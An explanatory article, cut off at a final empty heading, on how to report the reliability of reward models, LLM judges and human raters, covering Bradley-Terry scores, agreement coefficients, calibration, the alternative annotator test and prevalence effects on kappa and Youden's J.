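# How to state the reliability of reward models, automated graders and human evaluators

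## Evaluators and the parts of a reliability claim

People who build AI systems often have to decide which of two outputs is better, or whether an output is acceptable. For many tasks no program can check the answer, so they rely on evaluators, which are people or models that score or compare outputs. There are three kinds. Human raters read outputs and grade them or choose between them. Developers train a reward model, usually on records of which answers people preferred, to give any answer a numerical score. An LLM judge, or automated grader, is a large language model (the kind of system behind chat assistants) prompted to do the grading. Papers often report their evaluators' reliability, frequently as a single percentage, which is harder to interpret than it looks.

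Ranking models is the most visible use of evaluators. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put the same question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site collected around 30,000 votes in a month. Because human votes are slow and expensive to gather, the researchers also tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could replace the voters.

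Evaluators also measure safety, usually as the rate at which a model does something it should not. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow research-integrity norms when prompts push them not to, used two LLM judges to classify about 20,000 responses. Three people then labeled 1,000 responses by the same rules as a check.

In other uses the evaluator changes what the AI system does. It can select the best of several answers. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote 16 candidate answers to each prompt, 113 reward models each scored them, and the candidate that a reward model scored highest counted as the response. Evaluators can also supply the training signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, training adjusts a model, called the policy, so that its outputs earn higher scores from a reward model. An evaluator's mistakes then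 become part of the policy's behavior, whereas mistakes in a ranking only make the description of that behavior inaccurate.

### How two scores become a preference

A reward model's output is a bare number, say 2.0, with no unit. It acquires a meaning only next to the score of another answer to the same prompt. The usual link between the two is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If the reward model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 is

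P(answer 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

With scores of 2.0 and 1.0, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 also give 73%, because only the difference matters. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

Training uses the formula to infer scores from choices. Developers show the model many pairs in which a rater chose one answer and rejected the other, and they adjust the scores to make those choices as probable as possible. Malik and colleagues write the penalty for each pair as log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)). In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the answer with the score of 2.0, and 1.31 if the rater chose the other one. Adding the same constant to every score under one prompt leaves all the penalties unchanged, so training on such pairs does not fix the zero point.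 An answer that scores 2.0 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 1.5 on another.

An LLM judge can produce a preference probability in much the same way. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, which takes the log-probabilities that the judge assigns to answering "1" or "2" and normalizes them with the same exponential formula. In both cases the 73% is a prediction, and a researcher has to check whether raters would prefer the first answer in 73% of such pairs.

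### Four properties that share the word "reliability"

Measurement theory, the part of social science that studies how to turn concepts into scores, uses "reliability" narrowly to mean repeatability, which is whether an evaluator gives the same verdict on the same item each time. Repeatability is easy to measure because it needs no human labels, and it is easy to mistake for accuracy. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had the small open model LLaMA-3-8B score 300 responses three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. It gave three identical scores to 97.3% of the responses. Yet its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the average score of nine human raters, and they ran 23 points too high. The nine raters agreed closely with one another, so noise in the human scores is an unlikely explanation.

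That was a small judge scoring the output of GPT-2, a very weak model, so the exact numbers should not be applied to current systems. But the pattern also appears in stronger ones. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models as of April 2026. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B both scored above 0.95 on repeatability, yet both favored answers for their position on the page. Over pairs shown in both orders, an impartial judge would pick each position half the time. These two were off by 12.5 and 19.2 percentage points.

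Some statistics with "reliability" in their name hardly describe the evaluator. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists, then computed a standard reliability coefficient from educational testing. The coefficient was nearly the same for the judge's verdicts (0.5223) as for error-free verdicts (0.5231), because it mostly reflected how the answers varied. Zhu concludes that assessing the judge requires either correct labels for comparison or deliberate variation of the prompt.

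Another property is agreement with a reference label, the verdict that a study treats as correct. The label may come from human raters or from a verifiable answer, such as the solution to a math problem. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) calls this property human alignment and separates it from a judge's consistency with itself. Agreement between two judges does not establish that either agrees with the reference. The two judges in *SciIntBench* reached the same decision on 96.3% of responses, but two models that make the same errors would also agree, and only the human audit could reveal those errors.

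Validity means measuring what one intends to measure. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) write in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that random error harms reliability, while systematic error harms validity. Agreement with humans is one kind of evidence for validity, but it is only as good as the human labels. An evaluator can also agree with humans for the wrong reasons. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that predictors using only the surface form of the answers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in one widely used dataset.

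The same researchers tested validity more directly by asking judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. They made small edits to the claims, some changing only the phrasing and others changing the meaning, for instance by saying that a method works in all river basins when the original said it may work in one. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. Seven judges kept their verdict under 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it under only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. The cutoff used in the comparison requires high stability, which lowers sensitivity somewhat, but the cutoff alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. A judge could therefore do well on a test of stability and still miss most overstated claims.

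An evaluator is calibrated if the probabilities it attaches to its verdicts match how often those verdicts are right. For example, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be right. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 gave most of their verdicts with 90–100% confidence and were right much less often than that. A perfectly calibrated evaluator can still be useless, such as a judge that flips a coin between two answers and attaches 50% to every verdict.

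### Three meanings of "confidence"

"Confidence" causes similar trouble. In "95% confidence interval" it describes the procedure used to compute a range from data. If many teams repeated the study, about 95% of their ranges would contain the true value, provided the procedure estimates the right quantity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Suppose a model is right half the time. This judge will mark about 60% of its answers correct. With 10,000 answers, the ordinary 95% interval around that score runs from about 59% to 61%, and it will almost never contain the true 50%. More data would only narrow the interval around 60%.

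When a judge marks an answer "correct, 90% confident", the 90% describes only a single verdict, as does the 73% from the Bradley-Terry formula. The way to test such numbers is to check their calibration over many verdicts.

The statement "we have high confidence that this judge will work on medical questions" is an opinion about the evidence. No formula produces it, and it can reasonably reflect things the data do not cover, such as how closely medical questions resemble those in the study.

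A judge's stated confidence, the confidence interval for its accuracy, and the researchers' confidence in the result can all appear in one paper and differ. A judge might report 95% confidence in every verdict and be right on 70% of them. The study might give a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 73% for that accuracy, while the researchers have little confidence that the figure will hold for next year's models.

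### "Our judge agrees with humans 85% of the time"

Sentences like this one are common. The figure comes from a well-known study by Zheng and colleagues, who reported 85% agreement between GPT-4 and human labelers on MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. The humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. The sentence alone leaves out the six pieces of information that make up a complete reliability claim. The original study supplies nearly all of them.

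| Part of the claim | In the study by Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Which humans | 58 labelers, mostly graduate students |
| Which items | Pairs of answers to the 80 questions, from six models available in 2023 |
| Which measure | Share of matching votes, without ties and without pairs where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places |
| What uncertainty | 859 votes on the first turn; no interval in the results table |
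| Which judge version and prompt | GPT-4, with a prompt for comparing two answers, run in both orders |
| For what use | Ranking chat assistants by human preference |

The level of agreement depends heavily on how it is measured. In the same experiment, GPT-4 and the humans agree 85% of the time if ties and order-dependent verdicts are excluded, and 66% of the time if they are included. Random voting would reach 50% on the first measure and 33% on the second. Norman and colleagues report that 85% raw agreement on this benchmark corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.48, because kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

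The choice of items can change the agreement figure just as much. GPT-4 matched the human votes about 70% of the time when the two competing models were close in quality, and nearly 100% of the time when one was far better. An ordinary judge will therefore show high agreement on a test filled with lopsided pairs. The type of question matters as well. Norman and colleagues measured 84% agreement for Llama 3.3 70B on MT-bench and 66% on JudgeBench, whose labels are based on objective correctness.

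If a judge matches human judgments 85% of the time, the result is good when people match each other 81% of the time and mediocre when they match each other 97% of the time. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) therefore asks authors to report the reliability of the human judgments that the judge is supposed to predict. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also asks how authors recruited the human judges and whom those judges represent.

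The uncertainty depends first on the number of votes. If the 859 votes were independent, the 95% interval around 85% would run from roughly 83% to 87%. The actual interval is wider because the same people and questions recur, so the votes are not independent. With 100 independent votes, the interval would run from 78% to 92%, but a reader given only the 85% figure could not tell the difference.

The phrase "our judge" is also vague, because a judge's reliability depends on its prompt and its model. On ten math questions, each with the answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. Changing the model has less predictable effects. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) replaced a Qwen3 judge of 1.7 billion parameters with one of 32 billion,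 and accuracy rose from 46% to 68% on one dataset but fell from 78% to 77% on another. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni and colleagues complain that many papers name only "ChatGPT" as their judge, with no version, although providers update and retire such models without notice.

The intended use determines whether the other five parts are good enough. A judge that errs at random may still rank two very different models correctly, while the same errors could ruin an estimate of how often a model behaves unsafely. Success in one use does not guarantee success in another. In the experiments of Malik and colleagues, a reward model's benchmark score correlated strongly (0.87) with how well it picked the best of 16 answers. But in reinforcement learning, some top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy, mainly when they had been built on a different base model from the policy's. *Right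 Order, Wrong Scale* therefore tells authors to name the target of the judgment, whether a single response or a whole system, before they choose a judge.

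## Human raters and how far they agree

A human rater's label is a measurement, and it can be wrong. The same person may judge an answer differently on another day, and some raters are stricter than others. Ratings can also depend on things other than the answer, such as what raters were told about the model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each used one of six chat models for three tasks. A web page introduced the model beforehand, and for two-thirds of the participants it described a stronger or weaker model than the one they would use. Before using the model, people who expected a stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.79 for people who expected a weaker one. This gap narrowed after they worked with the model but did not close. The quality of their finished work depended on the model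 they had used, regardless of the description.

These were general impressions, and expectations may affect grades of single answers less. Still, a rater who knows which model wrote an answer may partly be grading the model's reputation. Many tasks have no more accurate measure to check raters against, so researchers estimate the size of the raters' errors from how far they agree with one another.

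### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

The share of items on which two raters agree is easy to compute, but it is high whenever one verdict is very common. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar, devised a coefficient that allows for this. It divides the disagreement between raters of the same item by the disagreement one would expect if the same labels were spread over the items at random:

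α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Negative values mean that raters disagree more than chance would make them.

Suppose two raters label ten answers as safe or unsafe. They both choose "safe" for seven answers and "unsafe" for one, and they split on the other two, so the observed disagreement is 0.20. Their 20 labels contain 16 "safe" and 4 "unsafe", so two labels drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 16 × 4 / (20 × 19), or 0.337. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.337, or 0.41. It is well below the raters' 80% agreement because labels paired at random would agree 66% of the time. If the raters had both marked four answers safe and four unsafe, and split on two, the same 80% agreement would give an alpha of 0.62. Krippendorff advised relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing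 only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80.

For numerical scores, alpha uses squared differences, so a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts as 1 and a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts as 16. Alpha can also be calculated when some labels are missing, because it uses any item with at least two labels, no matter who supplied them. It therefore suits large crowds in which each person labels only a few items.

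When the same raters give numerical scores to every item, the intraclass correlation (ICC) can show more. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + residual variance)

Rater variance reflects differences in strictness, and residual variance covers everything else. This version of the ICC measures absolute agreement, while another version, called consistency, ignores differences in strictness by leaving out the rater variance. If one rater scores five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another scores them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the item variance is 2.5, the rater variance is 2 and the residual variance is zero. Consistency is 1.00, but absolute agreement is 2.5/4.5, or 0.56. When an ICC is reported without its version, readers can't tell which of the two it is.

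The ICC also depends on the items being rated. If all the answers are about equally good, the item variance is small and the ICC will be low even with careful raters. ICCs from different sets of items are therefore hard to compare.

### What averaging several raters gains

Averaging reduces noise. If raters err independently, the mean of k raters has the same item variance as a single rater's scores but only one k-th of the noise. Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published the resulting formula in 1910. If one rater has reliability R, the average of k raters has reliability

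R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

| Reliability of one rater | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The first few extra raters increase the reliability of the average rating most. If a single rater's reliability is 0.40, the average of six raters has a reliability of 0.80. A study with five such raters could correctly report either 0.40 or 0.77, so it has to specify whether the figure is for one rater or for the average of all five.

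The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent. If every rater has heard that a model is excellent, they may all be too generous, and averaging a hundred of their scores will make the result more repeatable without removing the shared bias.

### Human agreement as a yardstick for a judge

Researchers often compare how well an LLM judge agrees with people to how well people agree with each other, reasoning that the judge can hardly be expected to do better. This works if both figures come from the same kind of comparison, but often the judge is compared with the human raters' majority vote, while the raters are compared with each other in pairs.

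Comparing a judge with the majority vote of several raters, but the raters only with one another, favors the judge. Suppose every rater answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and errs independently. Two raters then agree 68% of the time, because both are right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%. The majority of five raters is right 94% of the time. An equally accurate judge that also errs independently will agree with that majority on 77% of the questions, which looks clearly better than the 68% agreement between two raters. Even a judge that is right only 70% of the time will match the majority on 68%. To avoid this, researchers can compare the judge with one rater at a time, or compare each rater with the majority of the others.

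*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that used LLM judges for three decisions about formulas proposed by other models. The judges decided whether a formula written from memory matched a published one, whether a proposed law met a list of scientific requirements, and how much of a hidden equation a model had recovered. Five researchers with scientific training labeled 135 submissions for each decision, without seeing the judge's label or the name of the model that wrote the formula. The paper reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, and for the hidden equations it uses a version that penalizes large errors more than small ones.

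| Decision | Judge and expert majority | Pairs of experts (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Match with published formula | 0.77 | 0.76 (0.62–0.88) |
| Scientific requirements met | 0.82 | 0.87 (0.82–0.91) |
| Hidden equation recovered | 0.84 | 0.84 (0.74–0.90) |

Huang and colleagues conclude that judge–human agreement lies within the human range on all three decisions. On scientific requirements, however, the judge's agreement with the majority only equals that of the pair of experts who agreed least, even though comparison with a majority gives the judge an advantage. In the fairer comparison, with single experts, the judge's kappas ran from 0.66 to 0.88 across the three decisions, which overlaps widely with the range for pairs of experts. The conclusion therefore largely holds, though less clearly for scientific requirements.

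Even a fair comparison with human raters can be very easy for an automated grader to pass. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini graded business documents that employees of a clothing company had written with AI help. As a check, eight trained raters also graded 96 documents. They worked in four pairs, and both members of a pair graded the same 24 documents. They did not know GPT-4o-mini's scores or which experimental group a document came from. Of the 96 documents, 61 received two complete ratings.

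The raters agreed poorly with one another, with an ICC of 0.47 and a weighted kappa of 0.21. The ICC between the judge and the humans was 0.56, so the judge met the usual standard. But it scored the documents 4.9 points higher than the humans did, on scales with maximums of 22 points for one task and 20 for the other. Its ranking of the documents was much closer to theirs, with rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.58. This judge might be adequate for comparing two groups of documents if it overscores both by the same amount. Farach and colleagues found no significant difference in overscoring between their groups, although 61 documents are few for such a test. The judge would be a poor choice for estimating how many documents are excellent, because on the second task it gave full marks to 68% of all documents, while the human raters averaged 11.8 out of 20 on the ones they checked.

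This study also reports negative weighted kappas between the judge and the human raters, −0.40 and −0.21, which would mean they agreed less than expected by chance. The judge's generosity cannot explain this, because when two sets of scores rise and fall together, adding a constant to one of them pulls weighted kappa toward zero but not below it. The rank correlations and the ICC are all positive, so the negative sign may come from the calculation rather than from the judge. The study reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 next to the judge's bias, so the alpha probably includes the judge's scores and does not measure agreement among the humans alone.

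Morabito and colleagues also compared model-human agreement with agreement among humans on more subjective work, including humorous acronyms that participants invented with a model's help. GPT-5 graded the submissions, and its correlation with human raters was similar to the correlation among those raters. Claude Haiku 4.5 sorted participants' messages into collaborative and directive ones, and its agreement with people was fair, compared with moderate agreement among people. GPT-5's result is somewhat reassuring, but if people hardly agree on which acronyms are funny, a model can match that level of agreement while hardly agreeing with them.

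### Why raters disagree

Farach and colleagues attribute their raters' low agreement to an ambiguous rubric. That is plausible, since the rubric reserved the top score for "non-obvious insight" and similar qualities. But careless raters or questions with several defensible answers would also lower agreement, so a low coefficient alone cannot establish the cause.

Further checks can separate these causes. Raters who change their verdict when they see an item again are probably careless or unsure. If agreement rises after a rewrite of the rubric, the old wording was part of the problem. If raters are allowed to choose more than one answer and often do, the question has more than one reasonable answer.

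Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, tried the second of these checks on language models. Their rubric for the complexity of short stories defined a score of 2 only as "somewhat simple with few elaborate elements". They used a language model to write a more explicit version, with a step-by-step procedure and criteria such as whether the elements of a story connect. Models from different companies agreed more when they used the new version. The researchers did not test whether human raters would benefit.

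### Questions with several defensible answers

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines rating indeterminacy, which occurs when a rater may find more than one label reasonable for the same item. For example, a comment can be toxic if it is meant seriously and harmless if it is a joke, and the rating instructions may not cover such cases. Most studies require each rater to pick one label (forced choice). The alternative is to have raters mark every label they consider reasonable (response sets).

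Suppose 100 people rate such a comment. Thirty think only "toxic" is reasonable, 40 think only "not toxic" is, and 30 would accept either. If raters are forced to choose one label and the last 30 split evenly, 45 choose "toxic" and 55 choose "not toxic", so the reference label becomes "not toxic". Yet 60 would accept "toxic". A website that removes any comment most raters would accept as "toxic" would remove this one, but a judge that marked it toxic would count as wrong in the validation study.

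Collecting more votes does not solve the problem, because the same 45 to 55 split could come from 45 people who accept only "toxic" and 55 who accept only "not toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning that raters know what to do when several labels fit. Adding a "maybe" option would fully specify the task if raters were told to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

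Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse in use than judges chosen by response sets. On toxicity, forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small second to last, although Mistral Small's decisions matched the human response sets best.

The human response sets in these experiments were partly hypothetical, however, because the datasets contained only forced choices from people. The researchers had to assume how often a rater who picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They tried a range of values taken from the judges, for which they had both forced choices and response sets. On one task, rating the fluency of summaries, this share ran from 0.10 to 0.53 depending on the judge. The 31% therefore indicates how badly selection can go wrong,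 but how badly it usually does depends on real raters' response sets.

Whatever the exact figure, Guerdan and colleagues recommend fully specified instructions wherever possible. Otherwise, they recommend collecting response sets and comparing, for each label, the share of human responses that include it with the share of judge responses that do. If forced choices already exist, it helps to collect both formats for a small subset. In the experiments, 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as complete response sets. With forced choices alone, comparing the whole distribution of votes usually works better than comparing majority labels. Response sets take raters more effort, so they may cost more.

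### The alternative annotator test

Even with good labels, agreement figures do not settle whether an LLM judge may replace human raters. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three human raters and typically 50 to 100 items, most of them labeled by several people.

1. Set one rater aside; call her Ann. For each item she labeled, compute the share of the remaining raters who chose the same label as Ann, and the share who chose the same label as the judge. For numerical scores, use the distance from the remaining raters' scores instead.
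2. Count how often the judge does at least as well as Ann, and how often Ann does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share exceeds Ann's share minus a margin. The margin allows for the judge's lower cost. It is 0.10 if the raters are crowd workers, 0.15 if they are skilled annotators and 0.20 if they are experts.
4. Repeat this for every rater, and correct for the number of tests, because some would succeed by luck.
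5. Compute the winning rate, which is the share of raters against whom the judge succeeded. The judge passes if the rate is at least one half.

Suppose that over 100 items the judge matches the remaining raters better than Ann on 15, equally well on 65 and less well on 20. The judge does at least as well as Ann on 80% of items, and Ann does at least as well as the judge on 85%. With the expert margin of 0.20, the judge counts as beating Ann (p is about 0.007). With the crowd-worker margin of 0.10, it does not (p is about 0.20). A judge can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces. The choice of margin depends on costs, and the margin is widest for experts, whose work may be the most important to get right.

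Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some way of prompting. Results also varied within datasets: on images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on questions about color but struggled with questions about shape. With plain prompts, no model passed on MT-bench, the set of chat questions that gave Zheng and colleagues their 85% agreement figure. GPT-4o matched the majority vote on 68% of MT-bench items, while pairs of humans agreed on 66%. It would have passed by the loose yardstick, but it did not beat any of the raters under the test. However, MT-bench had only about two raters per item, which gave the test little data.

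The test also produces a number for comparing judges, the average advantage probability, which is the judge's share from step 2 averaged over the raters. Because ties count for the judge, this number can overstate how well the judge does against the raters. In the example, the judge's share against Ann is 80%, although Ann beats the judge more often than the judge beats her. Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for categorical labels, a judge that always gives the majority's answer scores 100%. A judge therefore does well by staying close to the consensus, even if it shares the raters' common mistakes.

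The alternative annotator test is harder to pass when raters disagree or data are sparse. Because its 288 raters each judged only ten pairs, *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a study of methods for steering how language models reason, treats the winning rate as uninformative and relies on the advantage probability. For raters who do not share items, *AltRA-Test* (2026) offers a variant that compares the judge with the whole pool of raters. It also warns against comparing results across kinds of tests, because the alternative annotator test checks whether a judge is not much worse than a human, while a "statistical Turing test" checks whether it is indistinguishable from one.

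### What to report about the raters

Readers need the number of raters per item as well as the total. Farach and colleagues had eight raters but only two per document, and the 288 raters in *STATe-of-Thoughts* each saw ten pairs. A report should describe the raters' expertise in the subject and any training for the task. It should print the instructions in full, including whether raters could choose a tie, "maybe" or several labels. It should also say whether raters were blinded to the model that produced each answer and to the judge's verdict, since knowing either could influence them.

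A report should name the coefficient used for each agreement figure and, for an ICC, the version. It should also make clear whether the figure describes single raters or their average, whether it includes the judge's scores, and whether the raters had discussed the items beforehand. Raters who have discussed their differences will agree more, but that agreement doesn't show how well they would agree independently.

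The report should explain how several verdicts became one reference label. Huang and colleagues took the majority of the five experts' labels, or the median if there was no majority. Other teams average scores or let a senior rater decide. Publishing the individual verdicts too lets readers see which labels were narrowly decided and try a different rule for combining them.

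## Measures of agreement, error and bias

Once a study has reference labels, researchers can count how often a judge departs from them and in which direction. For yes-or-no verdicts, all the common measures come from the same four counts. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give these counts for two judges that searched 1,000 responses for safety violations. According to the reference labels, 83 of the responses were violations. Judge A did as follows:

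| | Judge A flags it | Judge A passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 63 | 20 | 83 |
| No violation | 133 | 784 | 917 |
| Total | 196 | 804 | 1,000 |

Judge B was more cautious, catching 47 violations and raising 69 false alarms. The next table compares both judges with an imaginary judge that never flags anything.

| Measure | Definition | Judge A | Judge B | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
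| Raw agreement (accuracy) | Correct verdicts / all verdicts | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | Flagged violations / all violations | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Specificity | Passed harmless responses / all harmless responses | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Youden's J | Sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Positive predictive value (precision) | Correct flags / all flags | 0.32 | 0.41 | none |
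| Cohen's kappa | See below | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0 |

Raw agreement is misleading here because the useless judge scores highest on it. Balanced accuracy and J measure the same thing on different scales, and on both the useless judge scores no better than a coin flip.

Kappa compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_e is the agreement expected if the judge and the labels each flagged the same share of responses as they do now, but at random. Judge A flags 19.6% of responses and the labels flag 8.3%, so by chance both would flag 1.63% of responses and both would pass 73.73%. These sum to a p_e of 0.754, and kappa is (0.847 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754), or 0.38.

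Which judge is better depends on the measure. Judge A scores higher on J and balanced accuracy, while Judge B scores higher on raw agreement, positive predictive value and kappa. The rankings differ largely because violations are rare.

### Rare violations

The table below shows results for one judge, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, on three sets of responses. The sets differ only in prevalence, the share of responses that really are violations.

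| Prevalence | Flags that are right | Raw agreement | Kappa | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 92.5% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 67% | 94.5% | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 1% | 15% | 95.0% | 0.25 | 0.85 |

At a prevalence of 1%, 10,000 responses contain 100 violations, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless responses, or 495. Only 90 of its 585 flags are right, or about 15%. The judge's error rates have not changed, but far more of the responses are now harmless, so it raises more false alarms. For half of its flags to be right at this prevalence, it would need a specificity of about 0.991.

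Whether 15% is acceptable depends on the use. If a person reviews every flag, the judge reduces the number of responses to review from 10,000 to 585 and misses only ten violations. If a flag automatically blocks a response, about six of every seven blocked responses are harmless. The share of responses flagged, 5.85%, also overstates the true violation rate of 1%, but researchers can correct this error if they know the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

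A positive predictive value therefore holds only where violations are about as common as in the validation set. If researchers fill half of that set with violations to get enough examples, 95% of this judge's flags will be right on the set, but far fewer will be right in ordinary use, where violations are rarer.

### The case for Youden's J

Collot and colleagues argue that researchers who want to compare models should choose the judge with the highest J. If a share x of a model's responses are violations, the judge will flag a share

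y = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

The difference between two models' measured violation rates is J times the true difference. If the true rates are 10% and 20%, the judge from the last table measures 13.5% and 22%, so the ten-point difference shrinks to 8.5 points. Judge A would shrink it to 6.1 points and Judge B to 4.9. J does not change with prevalence if the judge's error rates stay the same, and it does not depend on which label counts as positive.

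The argument applies to judges that grade one response at a time. When a judge compares two answers in random order, the better one is equally likely to come first or second, so Collot and colleagues consider ordinary accuracy suitable.

But a large measured difference is only useful if it stands out from sampling noise, and false alarms add noise. Dividing J by the standard deviation of the judge's verdicts, √(y(1 − y)), shows how clearly a judge separates two similar models with a fixed number of responses. Judges A and B nearly tie at the prevalence in the example, with 1.55 and 1.53. Collot and colleagues compare two other judges at a prevalence of 20%. The first has a sensitivity of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.975, and the second has a sensitivity of 0.20 and no false alarms. They prefer the first because its J is 0.225 rather than 0.20, but the second separates models better by the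 noise calculation (1.02 against 0.88).

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges and five models to rank. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy ranked the models best in 75% of scenarios, compared with 68% for the judge with the highest accuracy and 62% for the judge with the highest F1, a common measure that averages precision and sensitivity. The simulation drew sensitivities and false-alarm rates at random between 0 and 1, so about half of its judges were worse than guessing. Real judges are rarely that bad, and the advantage of balanced accuracy may be smaller among them.

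A more serious limit, which Collot and colleagues acknowledge, is that the argument holds only if the judge has the same error rates on every model. Suppose two models both have a true violation rate of 10%, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 on both. If its specificity is 0.95 on one model's responses and 0.90 on the other's, the measured violation rates will be 13.5% and 18%. This can happen even when J is high. J is a sensible default for choosing a judge, but a paper should report all four counts, separately for each model if possible.

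### Objections to kappa

In the table on rare violations, kappa falls from 0.85 to 0.25 although the judge's error rates stay the same. When one label is very common, a few errors are enough to lower kappa sharply, as with Krippendorff's alpha. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of how language models extract legal reasoning, reports an extreme case. On its scale for the form of summaries, the ratings matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11.

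*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* recounts two paradoxes that Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti discussed. One is the effect of a common label. The other occurs when raters use the labels at different rates. Suppose two raters agree on 60 of 100 items. If one flags 60 items and the other 70, kappa is 0.13. If they flag 60 and 30, kappa doubles to 0.26, although they now differ much more about how common violations are.

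Another objection to kappa is that its correction for chance treats raters as if they always guessed, as *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* points out. Two experts may both pass nearly every response because nearly every response is fine, but kappa counts most of their agreement as chance.

Still, a low kappa can be a valid warning. At a prevalence of 1%, 85% of the example judge's flags are wrong, and a user who relies on individual flags should know that. But kappa depends on both the judge and the set of items, so kappas from different sets are hard to compare.

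Some researchers replace kappa with measures that are less affected by prevalence. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately lopsided, and reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa) sets chance agreement at 1/k for k labels, whatever their frequencies. With two labels it equals twice the raw agreement minus one, so it adds no information to raw agreement. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal conversations, treats a PABAK of at least 0.70 as strong agreement. A judge that never flags anything would reach that level whenever violations make up 15% of items or less. At a prevalence of 1%, it would get a PABAK of 0.98 and an AC1 of 0.99, while its kappa and J would both be zero. Sensitivity and specificity are safer for rare violations, because PABAK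 and AC1 can be high even when a judge misses every violation.

For numerical scores, researchers often report a correlation, which stays the same if a grader scores every item too high or too low by the same amount. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human ratings. Only 27 of those also passed a test of whether their kappa was in line with the kappa among humans, which averaged 0.80.

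### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

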